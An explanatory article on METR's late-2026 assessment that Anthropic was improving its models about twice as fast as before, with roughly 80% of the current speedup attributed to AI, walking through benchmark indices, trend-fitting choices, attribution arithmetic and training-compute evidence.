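# How much of Anthropic's 2026 speedup is due to AI: METR's 80% estimate

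## What did METR report about Anthropic?

Anthropic is an American AI company in San Francisco that develops the Claude models. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what advanced AI systems can do and studies the risks they pose. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, released on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before late 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speedup it saw in October 2026. It was also confident that faster growth in the computation used for training did not explain the change.

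METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in earlier trials of risk assessment, and says that these companies have given it access and tokens (the units in which AI companies measure model use). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story by Chan and Huamani (2026), reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations.

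Anthropic invited METR in while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly and named METR as a suitable outside evaluator. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a statement of 15 October, Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the material would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead read the material and publish their conclusions and what evidence they could.

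### How METR carried out the assessment

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on an AI news site, METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. METR wanted to find out whether the growth of Anthropic's internal capabilities had accelerated and, if so, how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

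The interviews supplemented a large amount of internal data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing figures and employee surveys. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's own list, which is more technical. It includes measurements from pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data, and from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. It also includes Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts of how a future model would score. METR called its access to this data "unprecedented".

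METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica notes, so it relied heavily on scores that Anthropic supplied to assess the newest models. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic kept the right to remove non-public information from the published text, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

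Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no money from Anthropic for the work but did accept free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. One member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed this person's work.

On the same day, METR published a second document based on the same access, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It covers what Anthropic had told the public in August about AI doing AI research. METR had also read a private version of the Risk Report and thought the public version understated the acceleration under way at the time.

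### The three findings

METR first judged that Anthropic was likely improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Well-specified tasks are those that a program or a language model can grade, such as a coding problem with a test that the answer must pass. Progress on messier work may not have doubled, and METR named this as one way its figure could be too high. The comparison relies on benchmark scores, which Anthropic combines into one number using its internal version of a public index. Chan and Huamani report that, by this measure, Anthropic made as much progress in the year to October 2026 as in the two years before October 2025.

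METR said the doubling was highly uncertain and that it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 times or 3 times. This range is better read as a judgement than as a confidence interval, which is what Mowshowitz calls it, because it reflects doubts that no statistical formula covers. The team did not fully agree on the estimate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes it to "most" of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, and the Associated Press story also mentions internal disagreement. Ambiguous evidence added to the difficulty. METR wrote that much of what it saw but could not publish had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it too.

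METR was less sure about the cause. It guessed that most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%, was due to AI, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. The 80% refers mostly to what people achieve using AI, because METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers did describe early signs that it might soon.

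The estimate also refers specifically to the acceleration as of October 2026, when METR's staff finished their work. METR thought that other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025, when Anthropic's progress first picked up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, similarly writes that the pace may have risen at first for a mix of reasons, while AI is probably the main reason it is still high. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted text.) If that is right, AI's share averaged over the whole year must be lower than its share at the end.

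Later accounts often obscure the fact that METR's estimate was about the current speedup, not the whole year. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) says that Anthropic's research accelerated over the past year and that METR attributed 80% of "this acceleration" to AI, which a reader could easily take as a claim about the whole year. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) keeps the word "current" and italicizes it. The difference matters for testing the claim, because evidence about what changed at Anthropic in November 2025 reveals little about what was driving its progress eleven months later.

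METR expressed real confidence only in its third finding, that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic can train each model with far more compute than the last, and get a better model for it, without any acceleration, if compute was already growing at the same rate. METR's confidence in this finding does not carry over to the 80% estimate, because ruling out faster compute growth does not show that AI caused the acceleration.

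### Compute, methods and the speed of research

Training compute is the computation a company uses to train a model, in both pretraining and reinforcement learning. More training compute generally makes a better model, and so do better methods, such as a more efficient model design or a less wasteful training procedure. Algorithmic progress is the improvement in these methods, which produces more capability from the same training compute. Cotra writes that Anthropic has sometimes called such innovations "compute multipliers". A method that makes training twice as efficient is worth as much as doubling the training compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by all these gains.

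Suppose a hypothetical company triples its training compute every year, and its methods also become three times as efficient every year. Its effective compute then grows ninefold in one year and 81-fold in two. If its progress doubles in speed, it must achieve the 81-fold gain in one year. If training compute still only triples, better methods must supply the remaining factor of 27, which used to take them three years. In this example, doubling the pace of overall progress therefore requires tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, because training compute grows no faster than before.

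METR had already defined faster AI progress by the growth of effective compute in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. In that study, METR asked participants about a threefold acceleration. Some participants seem to have understood the idea differently despite being given a definition. Outsiders cannot observe a company's effective compute directly, and the public case for the 2026 doubling relies on benchmark scores instead.

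Research into better methods also uses computation, because researchers usually test a new idea on a smaller scale before using it in a full training run. The computation used in these tests is called experiment compute, or R&D compute in Tadepalli's terms. Tadepalli explains that it depends on labour, since researchers think of the ideas and write the code that the computers run, and neither is worth much without the other. METR's confident finding is about training compute and doesn't establish how much a growing supply of experiment compute contributed. Tadepalli thinks it contributed a great deal.

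"Speeding up AI research" can mean three things: a faster researcher, a faster research programme, or models that improve faster. Suppose a researcher at the invented company takes ten days to write the code for an experiment, and the experiment then takes ten days to run. An AI model cuts the writing to one day. The researcher now writes code ten times as fast, but each experiment takes eleven days instead of twenty, so the research programme moves only about 1.8 times as fast. If methods improve in step with the number of experiments, while training compute grows as before, the company's models improve about 1.4 times as fast.

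The example is crude. Real teams run many experiments at once, and AI may also help them choose better ones, which would preserve more of the gain. The example also omits some losses. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) points out that researchers find the easiest ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work. Linch draws a comparison with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, where physicists who thought twice as fast would not have halved the time to an atomic bomb.

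Anyone making a claim about productivity therefore needs to state which speed they mean. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, strictly defines the researcher's speed. On one straightforward reading, a fourfold gain means that Anthropic would be equally happy with no AI assistance and employees who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Writing four times as much code falls well short of that. METR's doubling instead describes the rate at which finished models improve, and Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up that rate is a much bigger change than raising staff productivity by the same multiple.

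METR could measure the speedup by comparing Anthropic's recent results with its earlier ones. But to measure how much of the speedup AI caused, METR would have to know how fast Anthropic would have moved in the same months without AI, which no one can observe.

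## How was the speedup measured?

To compare Anthropic's recent pace with its earlier one, METR needed a single scale for models released more than two years apart. No one benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers) works for all of them. The best models of late 2026 score close to 100% on tests that distinguished between the models of early 2024, while the older models score close to zero on tests hard enough for the newer ones.

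### How many benchmarks become one score

The usual way around this is to combine many benchmarks. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this and places every model on one scale. A plain average would not work, because a model tested only on easy benchmarks could score higher than a better model tested on hard ones. The ECI instead uses a method from educational testing, where examiners face the same problem when they compare students who took different exams.

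The method estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes its simplest version, the Rasch model, in which the difference between ability and difficulty determines the probability of a correct answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives a slightly fuller formula for a mathematics index designed to be comparable with the ECI. In that formula, the probability is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. The logistic function, σ, is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When a equals 1, a model succeeds half the time on a question whose difficulty matches its ability, 73% of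 the time on a question one unit easier, and about 95% of the time on a question three units easier.

Estimating model ability and test difficulty together puts old and new models on the same scale, even if they never took the same test. Suppose an old model and an intermediate one both took test A, and the intermediate one and a new model both took test B. The intermediate model's two results show how much harder B is than A, which is enough to place all three models on the same scale.

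Anthropic's AECI applies this approach to its own models, including unreleased ones that Epoch AI cannot test. The two indices give different scores, so a score on one should not go on a graph of the other. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, scored 174 on the public ECI (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*) and 179.4 on the AECI (Lifland, 2026, *Seth Lifland's Shortform*). Unreleased models have no launch date, so METR dated them by the day when most Anthropic employees could first use them, as Brinsa explains.

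### Why a slope can stand for a rate of progress

If a company's best score rises by fifteen points in one year and thirty in the next, its progress on the index has doubled in speed. The size of a point is arbitrary, but this doesn't affect the comparison, because multiplying every score by ten would make both gains ten times as large and the second would still be twice the first.

The ratio depends on whether a point means the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as at the bottom, and there is some reason to think it roughly does. METR's best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. dprkay (2026) notes in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, that a steady rise in the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.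 A constant slope then means task length doubles at regular intervals, and a slope twice as steep means it doubles in half the time.

Linking the index to effective compute also requires assuming that every doubling of effective compute adds about the same number of points. A slope twice as steep then means that effective compute is doubling twice as often. If the gain in points per doubling changes along the scale, the AECI could speed up without effective compute growing any faster.

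### The main estimate and what it leaves out

In its main analysis, METR found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). dprkay's reanalysis puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which would make the baseline rate about 15.

The break also appears outside Anthropic's own index. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist found that Anthropic's slope on the ordinary ECI suddenly doubled in late 2025, without any internal models included, though the data are sparse and noisy. Anthropic's choice of benchmarks is therefore unlikely to have produced the whole effect.

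The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa reports that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It does not cover METR's choice of which models to include or its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed.

The choice of models matters because a company releases both large and small models, and a trend line fitted to all of them differs from one fitted only to those that set records. More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. When Epoch AI looked for acceleration across the industry in April 2026, it prepared its data in four ways, one of them to prevent this error, and its broad conclusions held under all four.

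The assumption about difficulty is less obvious but affects the result more. Benchmark results show which tasks are harder more reliably than they show how much harder those tasks are. For example, Anthropic's models might master a band of medium tasks in one year and a band of hard tasks in the next. The pace of progress would have stayed steady if both bands covered the same range of difficulty, but it would have doubled if the hard band covered twice the range, even though the models solved the same tasks in both cases.

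When METR varied this assumption, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A rate of 1.1 times the earlier one would mean hardly any acceleration. The published scores alone are therefore not enough to show that the rate doubled, and METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

METR found a much smaller acceleration, 1.4 times, when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for the gap. The data may have understated Anthropic's earlier figures, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. If Anthropic was already improving faster before October 2025 than its AECI scores suggest, 1.9 is too high. If other companies train more heavily towards benchmarks, their scores distort the comparison, and the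 figure from Anthropic's models alone is the better guide to Anthropic.

The history of the other companies may also be a factor. nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, which falls inside METR's baseline period. A trend line fitted to every company's models would include that earlier speedup in the baseline, making the later one look smaller.

### A single jump or a lasting change

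A year of fast progress can be described as a straight line that becomes steeper, or as a single large jump after which progress returns to its old pace. In Anthropic's case, the candidate for the jump is Claude Mythos Preview, the first model in a family above Opus, which was previously the company's most capable.

Suppose, in round numbers, that a company usually gains 15 points a year and that one exceptional model adds 12 more. The company gains 27 points that year, 1.8 times its usual amount, and 15 again the next year. If the slope had increased lastingly, it would gain 27 points in both years. A graph that ends soon after the exceptional model can look much the same in either case, but the company is still moving faster only if the slope stays steeper. METR's 80% refers to the acceleration current in October 2026, so it would not include a jump that was over by then.

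Some of the public evidence looks like a jump. Anthropic fitted a straight line to its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and found Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above it. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only about one point above the line, within the margin of error. If faster research had improved all of Anthropic's models, Opus 4.7 should arguably have been well above the line too. But it may have come out too early to benefit, because a new model has to be in use for some time before the research it helps with can improve a finished product.

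Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at the public models could defend the view that progress made a single jump at Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. That view is much harder to defend with the unreleased models included, which METR's graph identifies only by labels such as Model 2 and Model 3. After a single jump, later models would have improved from the new level at the old rate, but the graph shows them improving faster. An earlier estimate, which Mowshowitz places in "the Haiku system card" (the report on the model's testing that Anthropic published with it), had put the acceleration at about 1.7 times. Adding the newer internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9 times.

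Some of the unreleased models' scores may add little new information. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, so dprkay infers that each is another version of a public model, built on the same pretraining. The scores within each pair differ by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. Because of Model 4's timing and high score, dprkay guesses that it is probably a Mythos model. If these guesses are right, two of the unreleased points nearly duplicate public ones, and the evidence for a steeper slope comes mainly from the finished Model 3 and Model 4.

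The jump and the steeper slope are also compatible. dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph with different groups of models and different trend lines. One graph leaves out Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized family, and combines a jump at Mythos with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. dprkay accepts that METR's data rule out a jump alone, but thinks this combination fits them quite well. In another graph, the slope becomes 1.69 times as steep ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, a delay meant to give researchers time to learn to use a new model and to train its successors.

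When the Mythos models are also removed, the remaining models improve faster, at 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos family. The two trends cannot both last, because the lower line would soon cross the upper one. The Opus models may be catching up by learning from Mythos's outputs (distillation), though dprkay thinks this is only part of the explanation. The smaller models' fast improvement may therefore be temporary, and a line through all of Anthropic's models mixes this catching up with progress at the frontier.

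These redrawn graphs show that the published scores allow a smaller lasting acceleration than 1.9, but not that the smaller figure is better supported. A line with a jump can be adjusted in more ways, so it will nearly always fit the points more closely. A fairer test is to fit each curve to the earlier data and see how well it predicts the later data, as Epoch AI did in its study of the whole industry. On three of its four measures, the best predictions came from a curve that jumped and became two to three times as steep when reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) arrived in 2024. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so even this test did not determine the exact rate.

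dprkay's own conclusion is close to METR's for October: progress is now about twice as fast as before, but for much of 2026 it was nearer 1.5 times. The same post also warns that the error bars are very large and that the whole pattern could be noise that happens to match what people expected.

Data from after METR's visit favour the lasting change. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, gives further results from inside Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer. They include an AECI of 186.3 for an unreleased model. Lifland notes that this is about as far above Fable 5.2 as Opus 5.5 was above Opus 5. A commenter on Lifland's post calculated that an Opus model would have reached 185 by mid-November if progress had continued at the pace between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. By that calculation, the new model is on the recent trend, and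 there is no sign yet of a return to the old one. But this is only one more data point, and a comparison between an internal model and a released one depends on how long Anthropic had already been using the released one.

### Benchmarks near their ceiling

METR also noted that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already get nearly everything right. In the formula above, with a equal to 1, a model needs one extra unit of ability to go from 50% to 73%, and the same extra unit to go from 95% to 98%. When scores are near 100%, a few badly written questions or a little luck can therefore shift a model's estimated ability as much as a real advance would.

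Perfect scores are also a problem, because the formula reaches 100% only when ability is infinite, so analysts have to replace them with something slightly lower. Counting a perfect score as 99% puts the model 4.6 units above the question's difficulty, while counting it as 99.9% puts the same model 6.9 units above. Epoch AI's public index is affected too. It now uses a Bayesian model, which starts from stated assumptions and updates them with data. Barry, in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says that this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, but Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that the results still depend on how one treats perfect scores.

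Saturation could bias METR's estimate in either direction. If the tests are too easy for the newest models, the AECI understates their progress and the true acceleration is larger than estimated. If a generous treatment of near-perfect scores stretches the top of the scale, the true acceleration is smaller. Harder benchmarks help, but they take effort to make, and their makers target whatever current models find difficult. dprkay suspects that this practice, or the opposite one of training models for existing tests, may bring the trend in index scores closer to a straight line regardless of the underlying progress. Two weeks after the assessment, METR staff reported on public models in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

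Pretraining loss, which Kaplan published for Anthropic's models, measures how well a model compresses text after pretraining and requires no graded questions. It leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds later, including much of a model's skill at writing code and solving science problems. It can therefore help check one source of Anthropic's progress, but it cannot replace a measure of the finished models.

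### Tasks that a computer can grade

Even a perfect index of this kind would describe only well-specified tasks. AI companies can most directly improve their models on such tasks, because reinforcement learning needs a way to tell whether an answer is right. Epoch AI therefore cautions that the three measures in which it found acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and that progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere.

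The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. A computer can grade this work too, so easy grading does not guarantee faster progress. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not aimed their recent training at such restricted conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change.

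Evidence from work inside AI companies supports the same conclusion, though it comes from Anthropic's competitors. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons estimated from ECI scores with those that OpenAI and Google found for tasks in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the ECI-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the estimates were always too high by the same factor, they would still give the right growth rate, and METR's finding would not be undermined. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If the same is true at Anthropic, its models' usefulness in real research has sped up by less than their benchmark scores.

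The 80% is a share of the speedup, so this uncertainty also affects how much progress it represents. If Anthropic is moving at 1.1 times its baseline rate, AI has added less than a tenth of that baseline. If it is moving at 2.9 times the baseline, AI now adds more progress each year than Anthropic used to make in total.

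## What does "about 80% of the acceleration" mean in numbers?

METR's 80% is most naturally read as a share of Anthropic's extra speed above the baseline rate, not of all its progress. If the baseline rate is 1, METR's main estimate puts the recent pace at 1.9, so the extra speed is 0.9. On this reading, AI accounts for 80% of that, or 0.72, and other changes account for the remaining 0.18.

More generally, let R be the acceleration and s AI's share of it. AI's contribution alone would give a pace of 1 + s(R − 1), and the other factors alone would give 1 + (1 − s)(R − 1). With R = 1.9 and s = 0.8, Anthropic would now be moving at 1.72 times its old pace if it had gained AI's help and changed in no other way, and at 1.18 times if it had made all the other changes but gained nothing from AI.

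At 1.9 times the old pace, a year brings as much progress as 22.8 months used to. Of those months, 12 come from the old pace, 8.6 from AI and 2.2 from the other factors, so AI accounts for about 38% of all current progress. Applying the 80% to all progress instead would credit AI with 18.2 months and leave only 4.6 for everything else, which would mean that Anthropic without AI now achieves less than half of what it used to.

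The 38% covers only what AI has added since the baseline period. Anthropic's researchers already used AI before October 2025, and the baseline rate includes whatever they gained from it. No one has settled how much that was. Lifland and colleagues make one of their projections twice, once accepting staff's reports of their own speedup and once assuming that AI automated nothing meaningful a year ago. If AI was already speeding up baseline progress by 10%, its share of all current progress rises to about 43%.

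### How much depends on the size of the speedup

Neither number is certain, so the table applies the two formulas to a range of values for both, including METR's 1.3 and 3.

| Acceleration (R) | AI share (s) | Pace with AI's contribution only | Pace with the other factors only | AI's part of all current progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 50% | 1.15 | 1.15 | 12% |
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.24 | 1.06 | 18% |
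| 1.3 | 95% | 1.285 | 1.015 | 22% |
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.45 | 1.45 | 24% |
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.72 | 1.18 | 38% |
| 1.9 | 95% | 1.855 | 1.045 | 45% |
| 3 | 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 33% |
| 3 | 80% | 2.60 | 1.40 | 53% |
| 3 | 95% | 2.90 | 1.10 | 63% |

The size of the acceleration matters more than AI's share of it. If AI caused 95% of a 1.3-fold acceleration, it added less to Anthropic's pace than if it caused half of a 1.9-fold one. Mowshowitz reports METR's guess only as "a majority". For a 1.9-fold acceleration, that could mean AI alone would raise the pace to anywhere from 1.45 to 1.9 times the earlier pace.

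The table also treats the two numbers as independent, which they probably are not. Suppose the other factors add 0.18 to the pace regardless of the total. If the true acceleration is 1.3, AI caused only 40% of it, and if it is 3, AI caused 91%. Anyone who thinks METR's estimate of a doubling is too high therefore has some reason to lower the 80% as well.

### When the causes multiply

The arithmetic so far adds the gains from AI to the gains from other causes, but the two may multiply. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks some of the recent speedup happened because AI progress became easier to make. If researchers now learn more from each experiment, AI that helps them run more experiments also adds more to progress.

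Suppose AI multiplies the pace by 1.6 and the other factors multiply it by about 1.19, which together gives 1.9. AI's share of the 0.9 increase depends on the order in which we add the factors. If we add AI first, it raises the pace from 1 to 1.6 and accounts for 0.6 of the 0.9, or 67%. If we add it last, it raises the pace from 1.19 to 1.9 and accounts for 0.71 of the 0.9, or 79%.

Both calculations describe the same company. AI alone would add 0.6 and the other factors alone would add 0.19, which totals 0.79. The remaining 0.11 arises only when both are present, and it counts toward whichever cause is added last.

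The Shapley value averages each cause's share over every possible order of adding the causes. With two causes there are two orders, and AI's average share is about 73%. The method treats all causes alike, and their shares always add up to 100%. But it doesn't measure how much Anthropic would slow down if it lost its AI tools today. To calculate that, AI has to be added last, and removing it would cut the pace from 1.9 to 1.19.

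Another solution is to use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, so the order doesn't matter. In this example, AI's share is the logarithm of 1.6 divided by the logarithm of 1.9, which is also about 73%. The same method can turn METR's 80% into a speedup. AI contributes a factor of 1.9 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.67, and everything else contributes a factor of 1.9 to the power of 0.2, or about 1.14.

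METR's estimate of "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration fits any of these methods, which give similar results when the total acceleration is 1.9. If AI's share is 80%, AI multiplies the pace by 1.72 when it comes first, by 1.61 when it comes last, and by about 1.67 under either the Shapley or the logarithmic method. If the total acceleration were 3, the results would differ more, ranging from 2.14 to 2.6.

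Whether growth in experiment compute counts as an effect of AI makes a bigger difference. Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company had a strong incentive to expand its experiment compute in proportion. Counting that expansion as a separate cause brings AI's share in Tadepalli's calculation below 50%.

Tadepalli's argument uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress in methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Labour includes the work of both people and AI, and compute means experiment compute. If AI doubles a company's research labour and the company responds by doubling its experiment compute, progress in methods also doubles. By the logarithmic method, labour gets 55% of the credit and compute gets 45%.

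But if the company bought the extra compute only because AI had made it worth having, then neither input would have doubled without AI, and in that sense AI caused 100% of the speedup. That figure includes the company's response to AI as well as the 55% that AI contributed directly. Two people could therefore agree on everything that happened at Anthropic and still report very different shares. The larger figure is the one to use for estimating how Anthropic would have fared if AI had never helped its researchers, but predicting what would happen if regulators capped experiment compute requires keeping the two inputs separate.

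### Where the 1.7 comes from

Lifland and colleagues write for the AI Futures Project, a group that uses METR's figures in its forecasts of AI progress. They estimate that METR's report implies a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI, relative to Anthropic's historical pace. The simplest calculation that gives this figure is additive: 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.

Other calculations give nearly the same result. The logarithmic method gives 1.67 if the acceleration is 1.9 and 1.74 if it is exactly 2, and both round to 1.7. The additive method with an acceleration of exactly 2 gives 1.8. The rounding in METR's "around twice" therefore affects the result about as much as the choice of method does.

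This 1.7 is different from the earlier 1.7 in the Haiku system card, which covered the whole acceleration, whatever its cause. It is also lower than the figure Cotra uses in one calculation, which begins by supposing that AI is "roughly doubling capabilities progress overall". That rounds METR's figures up. For AI alone to double the pace while causing 80% of the acceleration, Anthropic would have to be moving at 2.25 times its baseline rate. Cotra then widens the estimate to allow for doubt about both the size of the speedup and AI's share of it.

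### One month's share and a whole year's

The 1.72 figure also combines a pace measured over a whole year with an AI share for the end of that year, which is justified only if Anthropic's pace stayed roughly constant all year.

A hypothetical company's pace could instead average 1.9 over the year but rise each quarter, while AI's share of the acceleration rises from 30% to 80%.

| Quarter | Pace | AI share | Added by AI | Added by other factors |
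|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 30% | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 50% | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 65% | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 80% | 1.12 | 0.28 |

Over the whole year, AI supplied 63% of this company's extra progress. Averaging the four quarterly percentages gives 56%, which is too low because more of the extra progress came in the later quarters, when AI's share was higher. With AI's contribution alone, the pace would have averaged 1.57 over the year and 2.12 in the last quarter. Applying the last quarter's 80% to the year's average pace gives 1.72, which is too high for the year and too low for the last quarter.

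Outsiders cannot make the same table for Anthropic because, as Davidson notes, the public text omits METR's details about the other causes at work in late 2025.

Lifland and colleagues' forecast allows a rough comparison with earlier in the year. In one version, they assume that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, compared with 1.7 in November. AI would then have added 0.2 times the baseline rate in May. If Anthropic was already moving at 1.9 times its baseline rate that month, AI accounted for only 22% of the acceleration (0.2 out of 0.9). If the pace was nearer 1.5, dprkay's estimate for much of 2026, AI accounted for about 40% (0.2 out of 0.5).

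The same two points give a rough figure for the whole year. Suppose AI added nothing in November 2025, and its contribution then rose steadily to 0.2 in May and 0.7 the following November. Its average over the year would be about 0.28, or about 31% of the 0.9 by which Anthropic's pace exceeded the baseline. The 1.2 for May is an assumption in a forecasting model, not a measurement, and a higher value would raise the result. But the calculation shows that AI could be causing about 80% of the acceleration by the end of the year and still have caused less than a third of the year's extra progress.

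## Why does METR rule out faster growth in training compute?

METR's report, as quoted by dprkay, ruled out "an acceleration in the scaling of training compute" as the cause of the speedup. The baseline rate already includes the progress that steady growth in compute produces, so compute could have caused the speedup only by growing faster.

### Why steady growth does not cause a speedup

Suppose two companies each quadruple their training compute every year, and better methods also quadruple what they get from each unit of compute. Each company's effective compute then doubles four times a year, twice from more compute and twice from better methods. In the third year, the second company starts multiplying its training compute by eight each year.

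| Year | First company's training compute | Doublings of effective compute that year | Second company's training compute | Doublings of effective compute that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 64 | 4 | 128 | 5 |
| 4 | 256 | 4 | 1,024 | 5 |

The first company adds 192 units of compute in year 4, compared with 48 in year 3, but its pace is the same in both years. The second company speeds up, but only by a quarter. This is because eightfold growth is three doublings of compute a year instead of two, while its methods improve no faster than before. To double its pace through training compute alone, it would have to multiply that compute by 64 every year.

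That figure may be too high, because spending on compute can also lead to better methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this effect in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They note that compute and METR's time horizon both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and derive that the two growth rates are proportional. By that rule, eightfold growth in compute makes progress 1.5 times as fast as fourfold growth does, and sixteenfold growth makes it twice as fast. If METR is right, Anthropic has since departed from this pattern, because its models began improving faster without faster growth in its training compute.

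With either figure, compute growth would have had to rise enormously to explain a doubling, and anyone with access to the company's records could hardly miss it. This is probably why METR is much surer of this finding than of the 80% estimate. Compute growth would be harder to rule out as the cause of a smaller acceleration. If the true acceleration were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, the invented company would only have to raise its compute growth from fourfold to between sixfold and ninefold.

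### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's list of the data it received, which Mowshowitz quotes, includes "training compute in each domain", presumably meaning pretraining and reinforcement learning, which the list names just before. METR could therefore compare how fast Anthropic's training compute grew before and after October 2025 without having to guess from a model's size or price.

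Little of this evidence seems to be public. METR reports that Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Training-compute figures fit that description, since they would show competitors how much compute Anthropic puts into each model and each stage of training. dprkay, who worked from the public text, could only guess where Mythos Preview would fall on a graph of training compute.

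Readers can therefore check the speedup against published benchmark scores, but they have to trust what METR says about compute. They also have to trust its choice of which models to compare and its judgement of how much faster compute would have had to grow to count as an acceleration.

### What outsiders can estimate

The best outside figures measure spending on all compute and infrastructure, not just training. Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that this spending has roughly quadrupled every year at Anthropic and tripled at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. That is average growth of about 4.3 times a year, so spending in 2026 was not far above what steady quadrupling would have produced.

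This agrees with METR's finding but is much weaker evidence. Two end points cannot show whether growth picked up partway through. The money also pays for serving customers and running experiments, and the amount of computation a dollar buys changes as chips improve.

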